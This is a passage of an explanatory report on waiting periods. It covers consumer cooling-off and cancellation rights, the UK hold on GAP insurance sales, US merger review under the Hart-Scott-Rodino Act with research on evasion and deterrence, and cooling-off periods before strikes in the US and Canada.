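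Buyers who feel no attachment to a purchase may still keep it through inertia, because cancelling means finding the form, admitting a mistake and perhaps annoying someone. In the 1981 survey, the most common reason given by the few dissatisfied buyers who had taken no action was that they were not dissatisfied enough to bother, cited by 63 percent. About a quarter thought complaining would do no good, and as many did not want to offend the salesperson.

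Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an experiment at Deakin University in Australia that tried to observe inertia directly. Harrison and a colleague, Josh Newton, gave 759 people in an online survey a choice with either a cooling-off period or an opt-in, where the agreement lapses unless the buyer confirms it. People with a cooling-off period did not switch, even when they considered the alternative better. This suggests inertia or attachment, since nobody had to wait for a delivery to learn that another option was better. However, the survey is a weak test because nobody had a real contract to cancel.

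The opt-in also had a drawback. About 30 percent of people responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to go ahead. Some may have been glad to let the agreement lapse, but others probably wanted the product and had not got round to confirming. Harrison nevertheless recommends barring sellers from contacting buyers during the opt-in period, so that salespeople cannot pressure them again.

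Besides inertia and attachment, ignorance of the right to cancel probably keeps some buyers from cancelling, since spoken notice seems to increase cancellations. In 1981, only 43 percent of consumers mentioned a three-day right without prompting, although 80 percent of the buyers said someone had told them about a right to cancel.

### Could a right that few people use still be valuable?

A cancellation right might work by changing how sellers behave. A salesperson who expects customers to reconsider the next morning has less reason to pressure them the night before. If that happened, there would be few bad sales to cancel, and low use of the right would be a sign that it was working.

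Sovern doubts that the threat of cancellation is enough to deter high-pressure tactics. If those tactics win a seller 20 extra orders and 5 percent of those buyers cancel, the seller keeps 19 of the orders, so the tactics still pay. This argument is persuasive if pressured buyers cancel about as rarely as other buyers. They may cancel more often, and a survey that averages over all of a firm's buyers cannot show whether they do.

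Complaints are a more direct measure, but the old evidence conflicts. At the FTC's 1971 hearings on its rule, officials from several states reported that complaints about doorstep selling had fallen sharply after their laws took effect. Michigan already had such a law, yet its consumer council had received 68 complaints about these sales in a year. The buyer had tried to cancel within three business days in only seven of those cases. Buyers who cancelled without trouble had no reason to complain, so the share of unhappy buyers who used the right was probably higher than seven in 68.

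Many sellers had also allowed cancellations before the law required them to. Of 53 direct-selling executives who knew their company's pre-1974 policy, 81 percent said the company had let customers cancel, usually for longer than three days. The rule changed little for those firms' customers. Its value depends on how much it helps customers of firms that would otherwise have refused cancellations, and those firms are the least likely to answer a survey.

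Even if a cancellation right has no deterrent effect, it can be worth having when few buyers use it. If one buyer in 100 escapes a $5,000 contract that would have been worth nothing to them, the right saves buyers an average of $50 per contract. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. With numbers like these, the right would easily pass a cost-benefit test even if 99 percent of buyers never used it.

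In some markets, though, low use of cancellation rights does mean that they have little value. Traders in Victoria told researchers that people almost never cancel building contracts or agreements to move into a retirement village. Negotiations for these contracts take so long that people with doubts pull out before they sign and the cooling-off period begins.

### What happened when the UK held up the sale

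The closest test of a waiting period against a cancellation right comes from British car dealerships. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers the difference between what a motor insurer pays for a stolen or written-off car and what the owner paid or still owes. Dealers usually offer it while selling the car. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, found in 2014 that insurers paid out only £10 in claims for every £100 of premiums. Fifty-nine percent of people who bought GAP insurance from a dealer had not thought about it before that day.

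From September 2015, dealers could explain GAP insurance but had to wait two clear days before completing the sale, although a buyer who wanted it sooner could get back in touch the next day. Dealers also had to give buyers written information, including that other firms sold the same cover. British insurance rules already gave buyers at least 14 days to cancel such a policy, but most were not using this right.

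Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, estimated for the FCA that the rules cut dealers' GAP sales by 19 percent, with a range of 16 to 23 percent. They used difference-in-differences to compare GAP sales with sales of tyre and alloy wheel insurance, another dealer add-on that the new rules did not cover. Sales of the two products had followed similar trends before the change.

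The comparison matters a great deal, because the simple totals barely moved.

| Policies sold | Year before the rules | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By car dealers | 1,012,000 | 946,000 | 996,000 |
| By other sellers | 61,000 | 85,000 | 96,000 |

If sales in the first year were 19 percent lower than they would have been, dealers would otherwise have sold about 1.17 million policies, 15 percent more than the year before. That growth is possible, since many more people were buying cars on finance and so had a debt to insure. But dealers who could no longer sell GAP insurance on the spot may have pushed wheel insurance harder, which would exaggerate the effect. If wheel insurance sales rose by 5 percent for this reason, the true fall in GAP sales was about 15 percent.

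There was also much less data on wheel insurance. The FCA's *Technical Annex to Evaluation Paper 18/1* (2018) reports that 41 firms provided records of 4.3 million GAP policies, but only six of them provided wheel insurance records, covering 0.4 million policies.

Most of the lost buyers went without cover rather than buying it elsewhere. Even if every extra policy from other sellers went to someone who would have bought from a dealer, those policies would account for only 8 to 13 percent of the fall in dealer sales, compared with the FCA's forecast of about 70 percent. The regulator wanted people who had no use for the cover to go without it. Brauner and colleagues acknowledged that some people may have valued the cover and lost out, but they could not say how many.

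In a 2018 survey of 1,000 car buyers, 45 percent of those who bought from a dealer had shopped around, compared with 17 percent in the 2014 study, and the share who said a salesperson had convinced them fell from 78 to 32 percent. The two surveys recruited people differently, so the exact changes are unreliable, but differences this large probably reflect a real shift.

The evaluation cannot separate the effect of the two-day hold from that of the written information. Buyers remembered the information better than the hold, but generally found the extra time more useful. Also, 63 percent of those who bought from a dealer believed they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned it. Some dealers may have been evading the hold, or buyers may have remembered the day they decided and forgotten the day they signed. If evasion was common, a properly enforced hold would have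 had a larger effect.

Australia has a longer waiting period that covers more products. Sellers must wait four days after selling the main product before they can sell insurance to go with it. *Deferred Sales Model Class Exemptions*, an Australian Treasury document, says parliament passed the law in December 2020 after a royal commission into misconduct by banks and insurers. The rule took effect in October 2021, according to ASFA (2026), which represents Australian pension funds.

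There seems to be no Australian estimate of the change in sales like the British one. The law exempts some products, such as comprehensive car insurance sold as an extra, and Treasury's *Exposure draft legislation* (2026) would extend such exemptions. Exempt products could serve as a comparison group, as wheel insurance did in Britain. But the government exempts them because they are good value or compulsory, so their sales may change differently from those of other products even without the law.

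### Who should have to act?

A buyer who does nothing keeps the product under a cancellation window but goes without it under a hold, so the two rules lead to different mistakes. Suppose 100 people agree to buy something, 30 of them regret it the next day, and 40 percent of people never get round to acting, whether or not they regret it. A cancellation window leaves 12 people with a product they regret, while a hold leaves 28 without a product they still want. The hold produces more mistakes, but each may cost less. If keeping an unwanted product costs a buyer $300, and missing out on a wanted one costs $50 because they can still buy it next month, the window costs buyers $3,600 in total and the hold costs them $1,400.

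A hold is harder to justify if most people want the product or if going without it is dangerous. It suits GAP insurance because the average policy returned so little, and because a buyer who forgot about it could still get cover from another firm. A hold would be a poor way to sell compulsory car insurance. The 19 percent also warrants caution because some of it is probably a burden effect, in which people who still wanted the policy never completed a second conversation with the dealer.

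### How the rules change prices

Sellers can respond to either kind of rule by changing their prices, which can undo the benefit. Michel and Stenzel modelled a single seller whose customers vary in enthusiasm over time and may have projection bias, the tendency to expect their current mood to last.

In a hypothetical example, a kit for making one batch of wine costs $100 to produce. It is worth $200 to someone who is keen on the day they use it and $100 to someone who isn't. On any day half of people are keen, whatever their mood was before, so the kit is worth $150 on average. If the strength of the bias, α, is 0.4, someone who is keen today expects the kit to be worth $170, and someone who isn't expects $130.

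With no rule, the seller can charge $170 and sell to the keen half or charge $130 and sell to everyone. Out of 100 people, charging $170 earns 50 × $70 = $3,500 and charging $130 earns 100 × $30 = $3,000. The seller therefore charges $170, and the buyers lose an average of $20 each.

If a hold requires buyers to confirm the order at a later date, only 25 people will be keen both times, and selling to them at $170 would earn $1,750. The seller does better by cutting the price to $130 and selling to all 100, who gain an average of $20 each.

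A right to return the kit unused differs because people decide after it arrives, when they know how they feel. The seller's best price is $160. Everyone will order at that price, since even people who are not keen today expect the kit to be worth $160 if they become keen. The 50 who are keen when it arrives keep it and gain $40 each, and the other 50 return it. If returns cost nothing, buyers as a group gain as much as they do under the hold.

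However, if each return costs the seller $25 in postage and repacking, charging $160 earns a profit of only $1,750 after 50 returns. At $200, only the 50 people who are keen today order the kit and 25 of them keep it, but the profit is higher, at $1,875. Those 25 pay exactly what the kit is worth to them, so buyers no longer gain.

| Rule | Price | Kits kept, per 100 people | Seller's profit | Buyers' total gain |
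|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $170 | 50 | $3,500 | −$1,000 |
| Hold | $130 | 100 | $3,000 | +$2,000 |
| Return right, returns free | $160 | 50 | $3,000 | +$2,000 |
| Return right, $25 per return | $200 | 25 | $1,875 | $0 |

A hold does not always lower the price. If the kit cost $120 to make, the seller would keep charging $170 under a hold and sell only to the 25 people who were keen both times. Those buyers would still lose $20 each, but there would be half as many of them as with no rule. In this model, a return right never leaves buyers worse off on average, because nobody keeps a kit worth less to them than its price.

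Michel and Stenzel also argue that for some production costs a hold is better for buyers even when returns are free. Under their formulas, this is true only when the bias is strong enough (α above about 0.43 with the numbers here), although they present it as a general result.

GAP insurance looks more like the $120 kit than the $100 one. Sales fell, but Brauner and colleagues estimated that dealers' prices were only 2 to 3 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. The FCA had thought prices could fall by up to 17 percent. In the model, lower sales at a nearly unchanged price mean that the seller is still aiming at enthusiasts and that buyers gain mainly because fewer of them buy. The model fits GAP insurance only loosely, because car buyers also received new information, which it leaves out.

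### When a longer window backfires

Hoffmann, Inderst and Turlo modelled a market in which buyers make no mistakes. People try a product, learn whether it suits them, and can return it and buy from another firm. Each seller offers the return window that suits itself and its own customer, ignoring the profit other firms would make if the customer switched. People therefore return too few products, which might seem to justify a law requiring longer windows.

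Whether more time to cancel helps depends on what buyers do if they learn nothing new about the product. Suppose a jacket is worth $100 to the average buyer and the refund is $60. In a market where firms keep most of the gains from trade, shopping again might be worth only $20. Returning the jacket is then worth $80, the refund plus the value of shopping again, so an undecided buyer keeps it. More time can change that decision only by revealing reasons to return the jacket, so returns rise.

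In a more competitive market, shopping again might be worth $50. Returning the jacket is then worth $110, and an undecided buyer sends it back. Extra days can only reveal reasons to keep it, so returns fall and the original problem gets worse. The seller also bears the cost of goods staying in buyers' homes longer. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore conclude that longer windows help only where firms keep much of the gain, and even there only up to a point. By contrast, requiring a larger refund always increases returns in their model.

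This is theory, and it leaves out the inertia that seems to keep many real buyers from cancelling. In practice, it implies that someone has to pay for generous windows. If a shop sells 100 jackets, takes back 10 and loses $15 on each return, it has to recover about $1.70 from every jacket that customers keep. If a longer window doubled the returns, the figure would rise to $3.75, and careful shoppers who never return anything would pay it too.

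## What do merger waiting periods achieve that later enforcement could not?

A merger waiting period lets officials stop a harmful deal while the companies are still separate, which is much easier than splitting them up afterwards. It also discourages some competitors from trying to merge. When Congress exempted smaller American deals in 2001, investigations of those deals almost stopped, and mergers between competitors rose by about 324 a year. The exemption removed the duty to notify the government as well as the wait, so the increase cannot be attributed to the loss of the wait alone.

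### Why mergers were hard to undo

American law already banned mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but until the late 1970s companies did not have to report them in advance. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that officials had to find out about deals from the press and might miss any that the Wall Street Journal missed.

Companies that expected the government to object therefore had reason to close their mergers quickly and quietly, and these deals became known as "midnight mergers". By the time officials found out, the two businesses could be too entangled to separate. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* explains that even when the government proved a merger illegal, legal principles often kept courts from unwinding it.

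The best-known example is El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge took 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to Stapp's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019). Even a complete victory by then could not have compensated customers for the competition they had missed.

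### How the review works

Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which created a review period for large mergers. *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (Collins, 2026) describes the current procedure. Companies must generally report a deal worth more than $133.9 million, although deals of up to $535.5 million are exempt if the companies are small enough. The buyer and seller each file a form with the FTC and the Justice Department, including their revenues by industry and any studies their executives used to judge how the deal would affect competition.

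The companies then usually wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders or a sale in bankruptcy. If a deal looks worrying, one of the two agencies takes the case. Its staff typically call the companies within seven to ten days, ask for business plans and customer lists, and spend most of the remaining time interviewing customers. They give less weight to complaints from competitors, who may simply fear a more efficient rival.

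If the agency finds no problem, it can end the wait early at the companies' request or let the 30 days run out, and the deal can close. If the staff need slightly longer, the buyer can withdraw and refile, which restarts the clock. For more serious concerns, the agency issues a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then cannot close until 30 days after both have substantially complied, which typically takes 8 to 30 weeks. When Blockbuster tried to buy the rival video chain Hollywood Video in 2005, it sent the FTC the equivalent of more than 1,900 boxes of documents. Its outside lawyers spent almost 16,000 hours on the response, and the FTC still called it incomplete.

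The final 30 days are often too short to analyse so much material. An agency that runs out of time will probably sue, so companies usually promise to wait longer, often another 60 days.

The agency has to persuade a court to block the deal. On December 2, 2026, the FTC and several states sued to stop the uniform supplier Cintas from buying UniFirst for $5.5 billion. Both companies had certified compliance with their second requests two months earlier (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). Two months is twice the final waiting period, so the companies had presumably agreed to wait longer.

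Few deals get that far. The table covers the year to September 2025 and leaves out 62 reported deals for which the agencies could not have issued a second request.

| Stage | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,944 | 100% |
| Investigated | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Agency action against the deal | 16 | 0.8% |

Companies had reported some of the 16 deals the year before, so the last share is approximate. Agencies investigated the biggest deals most often. They investigated ten of the 19 worth more than $10 billion, but only seven of the 195 worth $200 million to $300 million.

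The number of filings has since grown. Robinson puts the preliminary total for the year to September 2026 at 2,555, although the previous year's preliminary count was about 5 percent too high.

A surge in deals can strain the review, because the waiting period stays the same length however many deals arrive. Between the 2020 and 2021 fiscal years, reported deals rose by 115 percent, from 1,637 to 3,520, but second requests rose by only 38 percent, from 48 to 66. The additional deals may have been less worrying on average, or the agencies may not have had enough staff to examine them.

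### What happened when smaller deals became exempt

The best evidence on the system comes from 2001, when Congress raised the reporting threshold from about $10 million to $50 million and notifications fell by 70 percent. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) found that investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, even though the agencies could still challenge any merger under the same legal standard.

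Wollmann compared deals small enough to become exempt with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers. The estimate is a difference between two differences in growth:

(small same-industry − small other) − (large same-industry − large other).

Suppose small same-industry mergers rose by 400 a year after the change and other small mergers rose by 100, a difference of 300. If the corresponding difference among large mergers was 20, the estimated effect is 280. The first subtraction removes anything that affected all small mergers, such as cheaper credit. The second removes anything that made companies in the same industry more eager to do mergers of any size.

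Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates that there were 324 extra mergers a year between companies in the same industry, equal to about a tenth of all mergers in an average year of the 1994–2011 data. The estimate barely changed when Wollmann excluded deals worth more than $150 million, which halved the comparison group, or software companies, which accounted for about a tenth of the exempt same-industry deals.

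A drop in court challenges cannot explain an increase this large. The FTC and Justice Department together took an average of about 46 formal actions a year against mergers of all sizes over the whole period. Even if every action had concerned a small deal and all had stopped in 2001, that would account for only about a seventh of the extra mergers. Most of the rest were probably deals that companies would not have proposed if they had expected a review. Wollmann attributed effectively all of the rise to the loss of this deterrent.

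Merger reviews therefore work differently from cooling-off periods. After South Korean courts introduced a wait for divorce, couples kept filing at about the same rate, and some changed their minds after filing. Companies' lawyers can predict what a merger review will find, so much of its effect occurs before anyone files. Counting only the deals that agencies stop would miss most of the effect.

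The 2019 study could not include deals with no published price, which are the majority. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2020), another study of deals that escape notice, also left them out. Wollmann later examined 73,685 deals without a published price in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* and found the same pattern. Mergers within an industry had risen and fallen with other mergers before 2001, then grew much faster.

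By the end of the period, deals with no published price had also become almost 50 percent more common relative to deals with a published price. Lawyers often warn clients that a public announcement can alert the authorities, so some companies probably kept quiet on purpose. If so, the exemption also reduced what officials could learn from the news.

Wollmann estimated that the extra mergers found in the 2019 study affected about $53 billion of output over ten years. A second figure, $658 billion, covers all exempt same-industry mergers after the threshold rose, with or without a published price. Many of those mergers would have happened anyway, so the second figure does not measure the effect of raising the threshold.

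### Did the extra mergers hurt anyone?

Stapp accepted that the exemption had increased mergers but argued that this did not show harm to consumers. A merger can lower costs, and two companies in the same official industry may not compete, such as a funeral home in Ohio and one in Oregon. In 16 of 19 price-fixing cases that Stapp cites, the official industry was at least ten times as large as the affected market.

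This is a fair objection, and Wollmann had acknowledged that the 2019 results could not show whether the exemption did more harm than good. Some of the 324 mergers may have been harmless deals that competitors had previously avoided for fear of a long investigation. The saving in paperwork is a less convincing explanation, since it applied to all small deals and should not have favoured those within an industry.

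Wollmann's later research gives a better answer for one industry, kidney dialysis. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes about 4,000 changes of ownership at American dialysis facilities between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report roughly half of them. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they use a nearby clinic, and a small purchase can therefore create a local monopoly. The government sets most prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality.

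The FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in up to about 90 percent of reported purchases that would have left a local market highly concentrated, but almost never in similar purchases exempt from reporting. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Neither measure had been worsening before the purchases, which makes it less likely that buyers were choosing clinics already in decline.

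Wollmann estimated that making companies report every dialysis deal would have produced about $2.1 billion in health benefits and cost the government $10 million. That cost leaves out the companies' own expenses, but including them would probably not make the costs exceed the benefits. If each of the 2,000 or so exempt purchases had required two filings, each taking 37 hours of work at $1,000 an hour, the companies would have spent about $148 million. The real figure would be lower because one deal often covers several clinics.

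These results show that a deal's size is a poor guide to harm when customers can only buy locally. They may not apply to industries with national markets, where a small acquisition is less likely to remove a customer's only alternative.

### What does the delay add to notice?

The exemption removed the notice that a deal was coming, the information in the filing and the wait before closing all at once, so Wollmann's estimates cannot show how much each contributed. Officials need to know about a merger before they can use a waiting period to examine it, and Microeconomic Insights calls timely information the main limit on enforcement. The near absence of challenges to exempt dialysis deals fits that view.

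If companies had to report mergers but not wait to complete them, enforcers would still face the El Paso problem of challenging a merger after it closed. In 2020, the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions, and its report revealed more than 1,000 deals that they had not previously reported. By then, it was too late to review those deals while the companies were still separate. A duty to report each deal on the day it closed might deter some harmful mergers, because buyers would expect an investigation. It would deter fewer if buyers thought they could keep what they had bought during a long case.

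Two purchases by the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences suggest how much the waiting period can matter. Edwards bought JC Medical without reporting the deal, and a day later agreed to buy JenaValve for $945 million. Both targets were developing devices to treat the same heart condition. The FTC sued over JenaValve in August 2025, and a court stopped that deal before it closed. JC Medical remained part of Edwards. The FTC announced penalties of $10 million for Edwards and $2 million for the seller of JC Medical, the largest total ever for failing to file. The contrast is only suggestive, because blocking the JenaValve purchase had already preserved a competitor and left less reason to undo the JC Medical one.

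A recent change to the filing form offers a rough test of the effect of requiring more information, because the waiting period stayed the same length. From February 2025, merging companies had to describe where their products overlapped, how they supplied each other and what acquisitions they had made in the previous five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) reports that the FTC expected the average filing to take 68 hours instead of 37.

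A federal judge in Texas struck down the new form in February 2026, finding that the FTC had not named any illegal merger in the old form's 46-year history that the new one would have prevented. That test is demanding because officials may never have examined the mergers the old form failed to flag. But they can investigate deals after closing, so the lack of any example is some evidence against large benefits from the new form.

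The agencies have gone back to the old form, though companies may still use the new one. The FTC has appealed, but the case is on hold while the FTC considers another revision. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the FTC aims to publish any proposal by the end of the year.

In February 2021 the agencies stopped ending waiting periods early, and they resumed doing so in 2025. This was also something like a test of delay on its own, because it didn't change which deals companies had to report.

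| Year to September | Requests to end the wait early | Granted | Second requests, share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,133 | 861 | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 1,345 | 5 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 780 | 0 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 858 | 3 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 911 | 265 | 2.1% |

The share of deals that drew second requests did not rise while early termination was suspended, which suggests that the extra days did not help officials spot many more problems. The surge in filings and changes in enforcement policy could have hidden a small effect. The agencies had normally ended waits early only for deals they did not want to investigate, so making those companies wait the full 30 days probably added little protection.

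### How companies avoid the wait

A company can evade the review by not filing or by leaving out damaging documents. The Justice Department accused the investment firm KKR of doing both. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) says the government's complaint covered at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. The complaint alleged that KKR had altered documents for eight of them, left out required documents for ten and failed to file for two. KKR agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier penalty under the Act, but a court has yet to approve the settlement.

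Other companies have structured a deal so that the rule seems not to apply. In March 2016, Toshiba needed to sell its medical business before its financial year ended, which left no time for a review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and options to buy the rest, while a specially created company held the voting shares. Canon took control only after filing and getting clearance in December. American officials said the arrangement was designed to avoid the wait, and Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty. The two penalties totaled less than 0.1 percent of the price, so a company that urgently needs cash might well do the same.

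It is less clear whether companies may lower a deal's price to avoid reporting it. Wollmann writes in an appendix that manipulating a deal's value for this purpose is illegal, but the law firm HSF Kramer argues that companies may price a deal just below the threshold to avoid reporting. There is little sign in the data that many did this. Wollmann found 12 deals valued between $49.75 million and $49.95 million, compared with 19 between $50.05 million and $50.25 million. Another 293 were priced at exactly $50 million. Some of those may have been priced to avoid reporting, but people also like round numbers.

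A harder case is Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with Groq, another maker of AI chips, in December 2025. Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired many of its key employees, including its chief executive and core engineers. Groq stayed independent and could still license the technology to others. Under the FTC's long-standing interpretation, neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring staff counts as buying assets, so the companies appear not to have filed, although the price was about 150 times the reporting threshold.

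On March 19, 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggesting that the deal may have broken the rule against transactions designed to avoid a filing. They argued that the licence would be worth less to other companies now that the people who could improve the technology worked for Nvidia. This is an allegation, not a finding by the agencies or a court.

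HSF Kramer argues that the rule covers such deals only if they involve some disguise. Unlike Canon's purchase, Nvidia's deal had no temporary owner and no later step in which Nvidia took over the rest of the company. FTC staff have proposed a stricter test based on whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. If Nvidia wanted only the engineers and the technology, it had a reason for the structure unrelated to the review. The senators have a stronger case under this test if Nvidia would have bought all of Groq without the waiting period.

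Changing the filing rules might be easier than proving a motive. In March 2026, the agencies asked for public comment on whether filing requirements should cover deals that combine licences with hiring. They can already investigate such deals, but without an automatic waiting period they may have to act after the staff have moved.

### What the wait costs harmless deals

About nine in ten reported deals go through without an investigation, so most companies that wait gain nothing from it. They also pay filing fees of $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the size of the deal.

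The delay can cost more than the fee. Suppose a merger would save two companies $12 million a year. Each month of waiting then costs them about $1 million. If the agencies had ended waiting periods early at the same rate in 2023 as in 2020, about 590 deals could have closed sooner. If each deal had offered the same savings as this example and closed two weeks earlier, the companies would have saved roughly $270 million in total. The real cost of the delay was probably lower, because many companies need those weeks anyway to arrange financing or get other approvals.

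Long investigations are a much heavier burden for the few companies that face them. Collins cites figures from the law firm Dechert showing that the average length of significant investigations, measured from the deal's announcement, rose from 7.1 months in 2011 to 12.3 months in 2025. The average fell to 9.9 months in the first half of 2026, but that covers only nine cases. The figures exclude investigations that ended without public action or statement, so they may not represent what happens to harmless deals.

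Some companies abandon their merger before a court decides whether it is legal. In the year to September 2025, the agencies counted four abandoned deals among their 18 enforcement actions. Two of the 18 actions concerned deals that companies had not reported. The agencies say they try to count only deals dropped because of competition problems found in their review. But a company may also abandon a deal because its financing is about to expire, which would be an effect of the burden of waiting even if officials had raised a reasonable concern.

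Early versions of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act included an automatic stay, but Congress removed it because delays of many months might "kill" most mergers. Peter Rodino, one of the Act's sponsors, said in 1976 that long delays and extended searches for documents should be rare. They are rare among all reported deals, but months of delay are now normal for a company that receives a second request.

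## Do cooling-off periods prevent strikes?

Cooling-off periods probably prevent few strikes, because both sides know when the wait will end and can prepare for it. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999) estimated in *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* that a ten-day wait in Canada lowered the chance of a strike by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rules that bring in a mediator or require a vote seem somewhat more effective, but later research makes that uncertain too.

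### How the rules work

The best-known rule is the emergency procedure in the American Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which followed a wave of national strikes. If a strike or lockout would affect a large part of an industry and endanger national health or safety, the president can appoint a board of inquiry. The attorney general can then ask a federal court for an injunction that stops the strike or lockout for up to 80 days.

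LeRoy and Johnson break down the 80 days in *Death by Lethal Injunction*. For the first 60, the union and employer negotiate with the help of federal mediators. The board then reports the employer's last offer, workers have 15 days to vote on it, and officials have five days to certify the result. If there is still no deal, the workers can strike. The court can only postpone the strike, and the board is not allowed to recommend terms, so the government has far less power here than in a merger review.

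An older law, the Railway Labor Act, covers railroads and airlines and imposes waits in stages. Federal mediators decide when talks have failed. If either side then refuses arbitration, a 30-day wait begins. The president can add about 60 days by appointing an emergency board. The board has 30 days to recommend a settlement, and the two sides must wait another 30 days after it reports. Congress can also impose a settlement, as it did for the freight railroads in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has never intervened in a dispute under Taft-Hartley's emergency rules.

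Canadian laws are more useful for research because each province sets its own. Between 1967 and 1993, most provinces required conciliation, in which a government official tried to help the two sides agree, before a strike. Some added a second stage, in which a three-person board published recommendations. Many provinces then imposed a cooling-off period of two days to three weeks. Several also required a majority of workers to vote for a strike before it could begin.

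### Why planners can absorb a delay

A strike is usually a tactic that union leaders have planned and members have discussed for weeks. The usual case for a cooling-off period instead assumes that anger is part of the problem, as it was for some players in the ultimatum experiments, who calmed down after a day's wait. Cramton and colleagues treat strikes as a problem of information. The union doesn't know how much the employer can afford, so even a prosperous company has reason to say it can't pay more. The company can make that claim believable by enduring a costly strike.

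Suppose a union wants a pay rise that would cost a company $3 million more than the company has offered. A prosperous company would lose $100,000 for each day of a strike, and a struggling one, with fewer orders to fill, would lose $40,000. The union will accept the lower offer only from a company that has sat through a strike of T days. A prosperous company would rather pay the full rise at once if

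T × $100,000 > $3 million.

The strike therefore has to last about 30 days to tell the two companies apart. A struggling company would lose $1.2 million in that time, which is still less than the pay rise would cost.

A ten-day cooling-off period in which everyone works at the old wage would only postpone this strike by ten days. Neither company would lose anything by waiting, so the union would learn nothing and still need a 30-day strike. If workers can disrupt work during the wait, perhaps by refusing overtime, the delay replaces part of the strike. If the disruption cost the prosperous company $20,000 a day, ten days of it would cut the necessary strike from 30 days to 28. For the same reason, Cramton and colleagues expected a ten-day wait to shorten strikes by less than ten days.

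Preparation can more than cancel that gain. If the company spends the ten days building up stock, and a strike then costs it only $70,000 a day, the strike has to last 40 days. Unions can prepare too, by raising money for strike pay or finding members temporary work, so a delay may favour whichever side prepares better.

A fixed wait also moves the deadline, so negotiators who save their best offer for the last moment will save it for the end of the wait. LeRoy and Johnson quote a 1951 legal review which found that when a president appointed a board before a strike began, the two sides often stopped negotiating until the court issued its injunction.

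Sailors' unions on the Pacific coast showed how precisely a union can plan around a known delay. In 1962 a court suspended their strike for 80 days, but many voyages took longer than that. Before members signed on, the unions demanded a clause letting them strike after the eightieth day and requiring employers to pay for their journey home. A district court banned the clause, a ruling that would have kept the sailors at work for months, but an appeals court ruled that the limit was 80 days even at sea. Unlike companies that restructured mergers to escape review, the sailors did not need to evade the rule.

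### What the Canadian studies found

Cramton and colleagues studied 4,340 private-sector contracts from January 1967 to March 1993, each covering at least 500 workers. About 16 percent of negotiations led to a strike, and the average strike lasted 59 days. The table's results for strike length come from their larger sample of 12,929 strikes of all sizes. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

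| Rule | Chance of a strike | Length of strikes | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period, per ten days | −0.8 points | No change | −4.2%* |
| Conciliation officer | −1.5 points | +21% | +2.8% |
| Conciliation officer and board | −3.7 points | −4% | +2.0% |
| Mandatory strike vote | −7.5 points* | −24%* | +0.9% |

The estimated effect of cooling-off periods on strikes is close to zero but imprecise. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 8, so the study cannot rule out a large benefit. An earlier study, Gunderson, Kervin and Reid's *The Effect of Labour Relations Legislation on Strike Incidence* (1989), examined 3,347 agreements and also found no significant link between the length of the cooling-off period and the chance of a strike.

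The two studies disagree more about conciliation. Gunderson and colleagues found that conciliation boards significantly reduced strikes. Cramton and colleagues reproduced that result for the same years, 1971 to 1985, but when they added earlier and later years, the effect was much smaller and no longer significant.

In the 1999 study, waiting had its clearest effect on pay. For an average contract, covering about 1,500 workers, each week of cooling off saved roughly $40,000 in strike costs and lowered total wages by $2.6 million, in 1993 Canadian dollars. The wage loss was about $1,700 per worker over a little more than two years. If those figures are right, the rule did almost nothing to prevent strikes and shifted a substantial amount of money from workers to employers.

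The finding that cooling-off periods go with lower wages may not be right. Dachis and Hebdon (2010), in *The Laws of Unintended Consequence*, used similar government records for 1978 to 2008 and found that each day of cooling off went with wages 0.4 percent higher, or about 4 percent for ten days. The two datasets overlap by fifteen years, so a real and stable effect should have had the same sign in both. It is safer not to rely on either wage estimate.

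Dachis and Hebdon also found that each day of cooling off made strikes about 2.5 percent longer, although this was significant only at the 10 percent level. For a 60-day strike, each day of waiting would add a day and a half. Stockpiling could explain this, as in the example above. Dachis and Hebdon did not report how cooling-off periods affected the number of strikes.

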